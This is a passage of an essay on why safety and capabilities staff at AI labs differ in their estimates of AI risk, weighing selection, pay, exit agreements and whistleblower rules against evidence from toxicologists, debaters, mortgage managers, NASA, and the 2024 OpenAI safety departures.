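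Some people who worry about AI risk deliberately choose capabilities work. An engineer who takes over a tedious infrastructure job may free a colleague to do interpretability research. Others hope to influence a training team from within, to raise the alarm if something goes badly wrong, or to earn money they can give away. An engineer might also think that somebody will build superintelligence regardless, and that the danger is smaller if a careful company builds it first. These reasons are coherent, but someone who took the job because it was exciting and well paid would also use them to justify the choice afterward.

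Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has given one of the fullest accounts by a capabilities leader worried about AI risk. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they could scale up the training of reasoning models. He writes that they stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would in their lifetimes see machines meaningfully smarter than people, and wondering how to alert others.

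He kept building them because, he says, OpenAI concluded around 2017 that it could influence how powerful AI turns out only if it stayed at the frontier, which would take far more computing power. He adds that alignment advances have tended to come from capabilities research. Reasoning models, for example, made it possible to monitor what a model writes while it works through a problem. He also thinks that defending against other people's dangerous AI will take powerful, aligned AI, and calls this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

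Someone who accepts all this could be more worried than most safety researchers and still want to run training. If there are many people like Pachocki, worry doesn't predict role well, and selection explains less of any gap between the two groups. But he published the essay on his employer's website in 2026, describing what he had thought years before, and its reasoning justifies the job he already had, so it is weaker evidence than a diary from 2017 would be.

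### People who changed roles

Some people who switched into safety work left a public record of their views before they moved. These records can help test whether worry about risk leads people into safety work or results from it, though only partially. The worry should appear before the move in the first case and after it in the second.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, became known for his work in reinforcement learning and led the creation of ChatGPT. In 2021 he published an imaginary debate between a sceptic and an advocate of alignment research, and said he mostly agreed with the advocate. In May 2024, while he was running post-training and Jan Leike still led alignment, he gave the podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Asked what OpenAI should do if artificial general intelligence arrived in 2025, he said it might want to slow training and deployment a little until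 it was confident it could handle the system safely. A commentary, *On Dwarkesh’s Podcast with OpenAI’s John Schulman*, found that the interview showed a basic but not yet deep understanding of the key concepts.

Leike resigned the same month, and OpenAI put Schulman in charge of alignment research. In August Schulman moved to Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research. He left Anthropic early in 2025 and became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that trains models.

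Schulman was interested in alignment at least three years before he took an alignment job, which suggests that his interest led him to the work rather than the other way round. Leike's exit created the vacancy, so management's choice also played a part. Schulman doesn't seem to have published a risk estimate, so nobody can say whether the alignment work made him more worried. A survey that grouped staff by current job would have put him in the capabilities group in April 2024, the safety group that June and probably the capabilities group again a year later, though his opinion may have stayed the same throughout.

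Ilya Sutskever's worry also predated his change of role. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) recounts that he co-wrote the 2012 paper that helped start the deep learning boom and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. In the 2019 documentary *iHuman*, he said advanced AI might treat people the way people treat animals when they build a highway, without hatred but without asking permission. In 2023, he and Leike became co-leaders of a new team for aligning superintelligence, and their announcement said that superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

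In November 2025, Sutskever, who was by then running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, said that AI was moving from an age of scaling into a new age of research. That view of how progress will happen doesn't show whether he had become more or less worried about its consequences.

Dario Amodei moved from safety work to broader research leadership. In 2016 he was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out practical research problems about accidents in machine learning systems. He then led safety work at OpenAI before taking charge of all its research. In 2025 he put the chance of things going really badly at 25%, which is some evidence that capabilities work doesn't reliably make people less worried, though there is no 2016 figure to compare it with. He was also running a company that presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, which gave him an incentive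 to emphasize risk.

All three men were on record as concerned about safety before they switched. But they are famous and could more or less choose their work, and their cases are well documented partly because they talked about the subject.

### Toxicologists and nuclear scientists

Other professions have the large samples that AI labs lack. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed members of the US Society of Toxicology about chemical risks. They asked whether a study showing that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably sure that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. Among toxicologists in industry, 22% agreed, less than half the share among those in universities or government.

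Researchers repeated the question in Canada, where 150 toxicologists replied (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, *Intuitive Toxicology II*), and in Britain, where 312 replied (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996, *Evaluating Chemical Risks*).

| Survey | Replies | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 170 | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 150 | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
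| Britain | 312 | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

Industry toxicologists were the least likely to agree in all three countries. The gap between industry and universities was 27 points in the first survey, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. Chance alone would typically move the gap by about 10 points in Canada, where the groups had only 37 to 60 people each, and by about 7 in Britain. Neither repeat is strong evidence alone, but it would be a modest coincidence if chance produced a gap in the same direction all three times.

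The toxicologists also answered a question that didn't mention cancer, about whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. In Canada the three groups hardly differed, with 68% to 72% agreeing that it does. In Britain, 52% of industry toxicologists agreed, compared with 37% of academics. *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic's abridged account of the American survey, reports the same reversal in the United States, where industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident in animal tests generally but less confident once a test had found cancer.

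That looks like Ben finding a result reassuring whichever way it comes out, as one would expect if employers' interests bias judgment. It could also have an innocent explanation. Researchers often give animals enormous doses, and 86% of the British toxicologists thought such studies overestimate human risk because some cancers appear only at high doses. People who run product tests for a living may think about that problem more often. Someone who holds this view can trust a negative result more than a positive one without contradicting themselves.

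Incentives explain the British risk ratings less well. Academics were over 15 points more likely than industry toxicologists to rate prescription drugs and workplace chemicals as a moderate or high risk, and employers' interests could explain that gap. But the gap was also over 15 points for alcohol and sunbathing, and a chemical company has little obvious reason to want its toxicologists to play down the risk of sunbathing. A general difference in outlook, which people may have had before they chose an employer, seems a more likely explanation.

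The two groups also differed in gender and experience. Women made up 38% of the academics and 23% of the industry toxicologists, and they gave higher risk ratings than men for almost every hazard. But even if women were 20 points more likely than men to call something risky, their larger share among the academics would add only about 3 points to the gap. Experience is harder to adjust for. Industry toxicologists had done more product testing and academics more research, so employer, work experience and prior outlook all vary together.

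Scientists' views of nuclear risk show a similar pattern, and they also vary by field of study. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared 1,011 scientists and engineers. The sample matches one described in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues), which had 570 members of a national science association in Colorado and 441 in New Mexico. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government saw greater risks than business consultants or scientists in federal organisations and private laboratories. Some of the sorting therefore probably happens when people choose a degree, before they apply for a job.

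A later study included a group that people join largely because of their views. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards*, surveyed 872 scientists and engineers at US national laboratories and 865 from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of nuclear programmes. They asked how small doses of radiation relate to cancer. Among the laboratory staff, 70.2% chose the least worrying answer, that doses below some threshold do almost no harm, compared with 47.7% of the advocacy group's members. It was the most common answer in both groups, even with such strong selection.

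Barke and colleagues list selection, peer influence and organisational interests as possible reasons why scientists' views vary with the group they belong to. Neither their survey nor the others can show how much each factor contributes, because people answered only once, after they had joined their group. The surveys also compare people at different employers rather than colleagues with different jobs at the same company.

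### Selection and good reasons

A lab's choice to fill its safety team with worried people isn't a good reason to dismiss the team's opinion. Someone may study the arguments about AI risk for a year, find them convincing and apply for a safety job for that reason. Selection explains why this person is on the safety team, but the worry came from the arguments. A capabilities researcher may also have read the arguments before joining and found them weak. Knowing that both formed their opinions before joining doesn't show which of them read more carefully.

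Selection limits what an outsider can learn from counting opinions. Suppose 1,000 engineers study the arguments about AI risk, 100 are convinced, and all 100 join safety teams. Or suppose 700 are convinced and 100 of those join. The safety teams are unanimous in both cases, but 10% of the engineers were convinced in the first and 70% in the second. To judge how persuasive informed people find the arguments, an outsider needs the figure for everyone who studied them, including those who went into capabilities work or stayed out of AI.

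People may also sort themselves by temperament. The Canadian toxicologists rated 38 hazards, and for 96% of the pairs of hazards, those who rated one higher tended to rate the other higher too. Those who worried more about nuclear power even tended to worry more about street drugs. A lab could ask about a few such hazards in its survey. If safety staff also give higher ratings to street drugs and sunbathing, part of the gap over AI probably comes from general caution. If they worry more only about AI, what they have read or seen about AI is a better explanation.

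## How pay, role and speech rules affect beliefs and statements

Ruth's job could explain her estimate of 1% in two ways. Working at the lab may have persuaded her that the risk is small. Or she may privately think it is 15% but say 1% to avoid conflict and protect the value of her shares. Outsiders can't tell which is true from her stated estimate alone.

An anonymous survey would fix the problem if she is only guarding her words, since she could safely write down 15%, but not if the job has changed her mind, because she would then honestly write down 1%.

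### Telling a changed belief from a guarded statement

Comparing what people say in private with what they say in public can help show whether an incentive affects their beliefs or only their statements. So can comparing their statements before and after the incentive ends, for example when they sell their shares or when a company lifts a ban on criticism.

| What the incentive changes | Private and public estimates | After the incentive ends |
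|---|---|---|
| Only what the person says | Differ | The public estimate moves to the private one |
| What the person believes | Match | Both stay put at first, then may drift back |
| Neither | Match | Both stay put |

The last two rows are nearly the same, so these comparisons detect people who withhold their views much better than people who have convinced themselves of something. Assigning roles at random avoids this problem, as long as people then answer in private and have no reason to slant their answers.

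### Debaters who persuaded themselves

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. In each round, the organisers announced a motion, assigned sides at random and gave the debaters 15 minutes to prepare without research. Just before speaking, the debaters privately estimated the probability that a relevant factual statement was true. For a motion regretting the EU's introduction of free movement, they estimated the chance that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll thought Europe's passport-free zone did their country more harm than good. Accurate answers improved their chances of a cash prize, so they had a financial reason not to slant their estimates.

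Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, their answers differed by 7 percentage points, with each group leaning towards the facts that suited its case. The debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the parallel debates, excluding their own, and the two groups' estimates differed by 6 points. Before the debate, their side made no clear difference to how they divided money between charities.

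After an hour of hearing the other side, the debaters' gap over facts had narrowed to about 5 points and their gap over who would win had widened slightly, but both changes could have been chance. They could name more opposing arguments than before, so they had been listening. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 did not narrow the gap over facts. It seemed to shrink the gap over who would win from 9 points to 5, but that drop could also have been chance. Debaters with above-median experience had a gap over facts of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the rest, but were just as biased about who would win.

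A tenfold prize should have made more difference if people had been slanting their answers on purpose. Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the effect to preparation: debaters spend their time building arguments for one side and then don't correct for that imbalance. Something similar may happen to Ruth and her colleague on the safety team when one prepares the case for a launch and the other prepares the case for delay. Their roles would then shape their beliefs by changing what they think about all week, even if neither wants a particular answer.

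In the tournaments, a side that debaters had held for only 15 minutes affected their view of the facts at least as much as their politics did, though the comparison is rough. Debaters assigned to a motion's side by lot leaned towards its version of the facts by 7 points, while those whose politics matched the motion leaned towards it by 4.6 points. Three quarters of the debaters were left-leaning, so politics had less room to matter than it would among the general public. But politics mattered more than the assigned side when debaters gave to charity.

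The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI risk. Near 50%, a 7-point gap means one side's odds are about 1.3 times the other's. The same factor would move someone from 8% to about 10%, which explains only about 2 points of a 17-point gap. The bias may build up over years in a job, though. On the other hand, the average effect among debaters was only about a fifth of that in earlier laboratory studies, including the experiments with plaintiffs and defendants, so roles probably affect people less in ordinary life than the laboratory figures suggest.

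An incentive to persuade others can have a similar effect. In an earlier experiment, which two of the same researchers describe on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2020), people took an intelligence test and bet on how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others of their ability became more confident in it themselves. A chief executive who pitches to investors every week and a safety researcher who pitches to a foundation are in much the same position.

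### What mortgage managers did with their own money

Before the 2008 financial crisis, securitisation managers traded bundles of home loans that banks had packaged for investors. When US house prices collapsed, many people assumed the managers had known trouble was coming and kept quiet to protect their bonuses.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked for signs of private doubt in the managers' own home purchases, where the managers had strong reason to act on their beliefs. They selected 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the industry's 2006 conference and used public records to trace the homes these managers had bought and sold. For comparison, they did the same for 400 analysts who covered large companies outside home building and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

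A manager who saw the crash coming might still have kept the family home, because selling is a nuisance and crashes are hard to time, but would at least have avoided buying a second home or moving somewhere more expensive. In 2005 the managers made about 12 such purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The difference from the analysts is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference from the lawyers isn't. The managers were also no quicker to sell during the boom. In Cheng and colleagues' model, the managers' housing portfolios returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts' from 2000 to 2010.

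Bonuses may have funded some of this buying. The managers' average income at the time of purchase rose by 37% between the early 2000s and the boom, while the analysts' rose by 16%. But anyone who expected a crash should have expected the bonuses to stop too, and Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers were more cautious relative to their income. The researchers could not see whether managers had bet against housing in other ways. The purchases are also weak evidence of what managers thought of the riskiest loans, which went to people much poorer than themselves.

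There is strong evidence against the idea that most managers knew of the danger and said nothing. Their pay may still have contributed, because bad incentives can distort what people believe, and Cheng and colleagues say their tests cannot show why the managers missed the danger. Managers who created and sold the bundles did worse with their own houses than those who bought bundles as investments. The sellers may have talked themselves into optimism, or people who were already optimistic may have chosen to become sellers.

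This test would be hard to run at an AI lab. A house buyer who expects a crash can avoid the loss, but nobody can avoid extinction by selling assets, or collect on a bet after it. If Ruth privately put the risk at 20%, she might save less for retirement because she might never spend the money. But a colleague who expects AI to make everyone rich would also save less, so it would be hard to infer someone's view of the risk from their savings.

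### The thousandfold gap at NASA

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

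Engineers also disagreed with each other. Those at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of a failure caused by the main engines at 1 in 300, while those at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100, and managers said 1 in 100,000. The Rocketdyne engineers' estimate was closer to the managers' than to the Marshall engineers', so employer seems to have mattered as well as role.

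Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' confidence. They may have exaggerated to keep government money coming, in which case the incentive affected their statements. Or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they had lost touch with their engineers. In a lecture the following year, Feynman (1987) combined these explanations. His theory was that NASA had oversold the shuttle to Congress, so its leaders preferred not to hear about the engineers' difficulties, because they could then be more "honest" when asking for funds. On this account, the incentive led managers to avoid evidence, which made their beliefs less accurate. Feynman added that many people had told him the theory was wrong.

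Some of what Richard Feynman found while investigating the Challenger disaster suggests that people's roles affect the risk estimates they state. At NASA's Marshall center, he asked three engineers and their manager to write down the probability that an engine failure would ruin a flight. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager, Lovingood, wrote that he could not quantify it, then said under pressure that he was 100 percent confident, and finally settled on 1 in 100,000. Lovingood had also trained as an engineer, so education doesn't explain the difference. But he was speaking in front of his staff and a government investigator, and we don't know what he would have said in private.

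Feynman found that the managers and engineers responsible for the shuttle's flight software talked to each other and kept to strict standards. Those managers depended on the same Congress for money, so the need for funds can't have been enough by itself to cut other managers off from their engineers. Bad news wasn't hard to find in the rest of the program either, since Feynman learned about the damaged seals that doomed Challenger from a briefing before the commission first met. The likeliest explanation is therefore that NASA's managers had a reason not to ask about problems and mostly didn't, though some may also have expressed more confidence than they had.

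Feynman recounts that a Mr Lund, of the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, reversed his opinion about launching after someone told him to put on his "management hat" instead of his "engineering hat". His evidence was the same in both roles. However, he was making a decision rather than estimating a probability, and he may have thought the danger just as great afterwards.

NASA's staff had far better data than anyone has about AI catastrophe. An official had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, but managers dismissed the comparison with the shuttle because those rockets carried no people. The shuttle program eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about one per 68 missions. AI labs may also differ from NASA in how worry varies by rank, since Samuel Marks reports that senior employees at the labs are more worried than junior ones.

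### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a strong reason to keep criticism to themselves. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms, in reports that Willison and Hasnain quote. They worked as follows:

1. Employees received much of their pay as equity. It vested over time, meaning that it became theirs, but OpenAI was a private company and they could generally sell only when it arranged a sale.
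2. When they left, a letter told them they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep the equity that had already vested.
3. The release barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it.
4. If they refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, they could lose all their vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

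An employment lawyer told Vox that the threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, people who signed could also be personally liable, without limit, for any harm they later did to the company's finances or reputation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and wanted to stay free to criticise it. He estimated that the equity he was giving up accounted for at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he could share his opinion of OpenAI but not reveal its secrets. A person close to the company told Piper they knew of nobody who had refused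 before Kokotajlo.

Giving up that much money is good evidence that he meant what he said. It also shows that outsiders could learn little from the silence of those who signed. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a departing researcher has serious concerns, and that 60% of researchers with such concerns would normally voice them publicly. If this researcher says nothing, the chance falls to 29%. If the agreement means that only 5% would speak, the chance falls only to 49%.

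Soon after the first Vox report, Sam Altman apologised in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He said that the provision should never have been in OpenAI's documents, that he had not known about it, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That last claim proves little, since almost everyone had given in to the threat. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whatever they had or hadn't signed, and released them from non-disparagement terms that weren't mutual. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, though he couldn't have known he would when he refused. US senators later asked OpenAI whether it would also stop using share sales to punish critics. It answered by repeating that it had never cancelled anyone's equity.

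Altman's claim of ignorance remains disputed. Vox published company documents from April 2023 with his signature on them. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* treats the signature as a sign that he did know, but he may have signed the documents without reading them. Fortune reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher then working at its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices.

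Anthropic, like OpenAI, had used non-disparagement clauses. It acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included them, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

Capabilities and safety staff at OpenAI faced the same exit terms, but the ban on criticism would have silenced worried people more than unworried ones, because people with no criticism to make had nothing to withhold. If more of the worried people worked on safety, former staff's public statements before May 2024 made the two groups look more alike than they were.

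### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two had worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to promise not to ban criticism about risk or punish it by withholding vested pay, and not to retaliate against people who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They also asked the companies to promise to support open criticism and to set up an anonymous way of taking concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body.

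Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes a New York Times report in which the whistleblowers accused OpenAI of putting profit and growth first and of using hardball tactics to stop workers voicing concerns. The signatures on their letter are a small test of whether employment affects speech. Five of the seven former OpenAI employees gave their names, while all four current employees stayed anonymous. Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI's staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and only about a quarter of signatories across all the labs withheld their names. That letter criticised no employer, and OpenAI endorsed it.

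The group argued in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower laws were of limited use because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and most of the risks the group feared involved no illegal act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. It bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

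The protection covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, so an employee who posts a warning online can't rely on it. It also covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ruth's colleague on the safety team almost certainly qualifies. Ruth, who keeps training runs going, probably doesn't, even if she is the first to notice something alarming. Other California law protects her if she reports a violation, but not if she reports a danger that breaks no law. So the law makes reporting such dangers safer mainly for staff who were already more likely to report them.

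In the European Union, the general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects workers in any role if they have reasonable grounds to think they are reporting a breach. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, proposed to protect employees and contractors who report dangers as well as violations. Neither measure does much to protect staff who state a general opinion about extinction, because such an opinion usually doesn't describe a breach of the law or a particular incident.

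### Pressure in both directions

If Ruth privately decides that the risk is 20%, her shares will not fall, but she may no longer be able to do the job in good conscience. If she leaves, she loses her unvested equity. A low estimate makes it easier to stay. Her friends on the training team have probably settled on a low estimate for similar reasons, and a higher one would put her in disagreement with them.

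A safety researcher has reasons to lean the other way. If the danger turned out to be tiny, the work would matter less, and the team might find it harder to compete with other teams for staff and computing power. Safety researchers also tend to have friends who are worried, so one who says at a safety conference that the problem looks overblown may be left out socially.

Safety staff don't always gain from giving higher risk estimates. A research programme is easiest to fund when the problem looks both serious and solvable, so a researcher who puts the risk at 99% has as much trouble justifying the funding as one who puts it at 0.1%. When Jan Leike says that alignment increasingly looks solvable, he makes the danger sound smaller, but he also makes his own field sound successful.

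A statement that goes against the speaker's interests is better evidence of what they believe than one that serves them. Jakub Pachocki, who runs research at OpenAI and builds models, had little to gain from saying that labs could not keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A safety researcher's equivalent would be saying that a well-known danger had not appeared. Few statements are such clear evidence, because most senior people have interests on both sides.

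### Whether alarm is marketing

The accusation that AI labs' warnings about risk are advertising matters most when a company is about to sell shares and wants to impress investors. NASA's managers had an incentive to play down risk instead, because Congress wanted a shuttle that worked.

Evidence from current and former staff suggests that their alarm is not mainly marketing. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before his shares vested, described people as more frightened in private than in public, the opposite of what marketing would produce. Kokotajlo kept warning after he chose to give up his equity, when he had nothing to sell. Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan to align superintelligence does not flatter the company, as marketing would.

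An ordinary employee also seems to have little financial reason to publish frightening claims about AI. Suppose someone owns $5 million in company shares and writes a frightening post that raises the company's value by 0.1%. They gain $5,000. If the post also raises the chance of a law that would cut the company's value by 10% by one percentage point, their expected loss is $5,000 too. The post then brings no expected net gain, even before counting the time spent writing it.

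The charge that warnings about AI risk are salesmanship is more plausible for chief executives than for other staff, because chief executives own more of the company, speak to investors directly and can move the share price. Their warnings can still be sincere, since a company can choose from its leaders' honest beliefs the warnings that make its models sound impressive and its caution sound valuable. Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must disclose the main risks to investors, and their lawyers would rather list too many than too few. A warning about catastrophe in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence of either fear or salesmanship.

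Marketing is also a poor explanation for disagreement inside a lab. If alarm raised the share price, Ruth and her colleague would have the same reason to spread it.

### Equal shares and unequal jobs

Safety and capabilities staff at the same lab often hold the same kind of equity. If it shifts everyone's risk estimates equally, it doesn't contribute to the disagreement between the two groups. The same applies to other forms of pay they share.

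Pay could still add to the gap if one group owns more shares. Suppose every $1 million in shares lowers a person's estimate by one point, and capabilities staff own $6 million on average while safety staff own $4 million. That would explain 2 points of a 17-point gap. Ruth might also think about her shares more than her colleague does, since her work raises their value more directly. But if incentives cause some of the gap, they probably do so mostly through pressures that differ by job, such as the esteem of teammates and the wish to do work that matters.

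A lab could check whether shareholdings affect beliefs about risk by comparing people who do the same job but hold very different amounts of equity, perhaps because they joined just before or just after the company's value rose sharply. If engineers with $20 million and engineers with $1 million give much the same answers in an anonymous survey, the size of a shareholding has little effect on belief. Early joiners may have arrived with different views, and some people who grew worried have already left, so the comparison would need to allow for both.

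## Departures over safety, from OpenAI in 2024 to Anthropic in 2026

At least eight prominent people who worked on safety, alignment or policy resigned from OpenAI in 2024. They gave quite different reasons, most of which concerned the company more than the technology.

### The Superalignment team and its computing power

Three of the eight came from the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years to find a way for humans to control AI much smarter than themselves. Leike planned to have AI do most of the alignment research, so the team had to train and test large models. It therefore competed for chips with colleagues preparing the next product.

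In 2023, OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. If the company's computing power then doubled every year, that amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. TIME describes a larger promise, 20% of OpenAI's total computing resources.

The team doesn't seem to have received even the smaller amount. Leike said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed for its research. In May 2024, Fortune cited people who knew the team's work as saying that the team's computing budget had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

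OpenAI dissolved the team that month, within days of both leaders' resignations, and moved its members into other research groups. It said this would integrate the work more deeply across the company. In August Sam Altman restated the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". The new wording covers much more than the original, including filters that block scams, so OpenAI could keep the new promise while devoting very little computing to superintelligence safety.

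### The OpenAI departures of 2024

William Saunders, who ran a small interpretability group on the Superalignment team, left in February after three years at OpenAI. He later told a Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence on its own. On a podcast that summer, he said he used to ask himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic, and that he resigned because he didn't want to work for the Titanic.

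Daniel Kokotajlo left in April for much the same reason, and risked his equity to say so publicly. That June he told The New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. He had published a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress in 2021, the year before he joined OpenAI, so he took that prospect seriously before he had access to internal information.

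OpenAI also dismissed two researchers in April, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner, who worked on Superalignment, said he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that his memo to the board about weak security was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to it. The dispute is relevant to how OpenAI treats critics, but it offers little evidence of how the two men's risk estimates compared with their colleagues', because neither chose to leave.

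Sutskever announced his resignation on 14 May. The previous November he had voted to remove Altman and then said he regretted it. In his farewell post he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him. He may have been sincere, but OpenAI's exit terms still penalized criticism that week, so the post is weak evidence of what he thought about safety at OpenAI.

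Leike resigned at about the same time and was much less polite. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time until they reached a breaking point, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman thanked him and agreed that the company had more to do. In a longer reply, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the company's record and said that nobody had a proven playbook for building such systems. By the end of the month, Leike was doing similar work at Anthropic.

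John Schulman followed Leike to Anthropic in August. He praised OpenAI's leaders for supporting alignment, which was nearly the opposite of what Leike had said three months earlier. Schulman may have been more tactful, or OpenAI may have given alignment more support after the bad publicity. He had also run post-training, which probably never struggled to get computing power.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence, left in October. He wanted to be less biased and to publish more freely than the company's reviews allowed. He wrote that people were right to question policy ideas from industry, given the financial conflicts of interest. He also wrote that no lab, including OpenAI, was ready for such systems, and that the world wasn't ready either. Many people quoted that line as a warning. Brundage added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders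 would disagree with it, and that being ready now was a different question from being on track to be ready in time. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision.

The company disbanded his team. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on it, left at the end of November, saying she thought she could pursue the same mission better from outside. She had also found some of the past year's changes unsettling, including the departure of many people who had shaped the company's culture.

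Steven Adler left in November too, after four years of safety work, and explained why in January 2025. He said that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development", that the AI race was a very risky gamble, and that no lab had a solution to alignment.

### Five kinds of reason

The reasons these eight people gave fall roughly into five kinds: a higher estimate of the danger, distrust of the leadership, a lack of resources, better work elsewhere, and the freedom to speak.

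| Person | Left OpenAI | Work | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | February 2024 | Interpretability | Distrust of leadership |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Governance | Distrust of leadership, freedom to speak |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | Chief scientist, Superalignment | Better work elsewhere |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Superalignment | Lack of resources, distrust of leadership |
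| John Schulman | August 2024 | Post-training, alignment | Better work elsewhere |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Policy | Freedom to speak, better work elsewhere |
| Rosie Campbell | November 2024 | Policy | Better work elsewhere, unease at changes in the company |
| Steven Adler | November 2024 | Safety | Higher estimate of the danger |

Only Adler's explanation is mainly about how dangerous AI is. Some of the others were probably just as frightened, and Kokotajlo certainly was. But a person could leave for any of the other four reasons and still agree completely with the lab's engineers about the technology.

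Distrust of leadership can still produce different risk estimates. Suppose two employees agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if their company behaves carefully and 20% if it doesn't. One thinks its leaders are 90% likely to behave carefully, which makes the overall risk 6.5%. The other puts that likelihood at 30%, which makes the risk 15.5%. A survey would show a 9-point gap between them, even though they disagree about Sam Altman rather than about AI. Exposure could also explain that disagreement, since people who meet with a chief executive learn things about him that an engineer who keeps the chips running doesn't.

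Paul Christiano's earlier departure shows that a high risk estimate may have little to do with why someone leaves a lab. He left OpenAI in 2021, and Fortune (2023) quotes his explanation that he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions in alignment, for which OpenAI "isn't the best" place. Without that explanation, his high risk estimates of 2023 would suggest that he left out of fear. He has since joined OpenAI's board.

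### Departures from other labs

Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023, is the best-known example of someone leaving a company to speak freely. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how that affected Google. He had no particular quarrel with the company, which he said had acted very responsibly.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would back AI safety research, among other things. He had helped build xAI's models and computing infrastructure. He described a dinner at which the physicist Max Tegmark showed him a photograph of his young sons and asked how to build AI safely enough for children to flourish. In his farewell, Babuschkin wrote warmly about Musk and presented the new firm as a continuation of his own mission.

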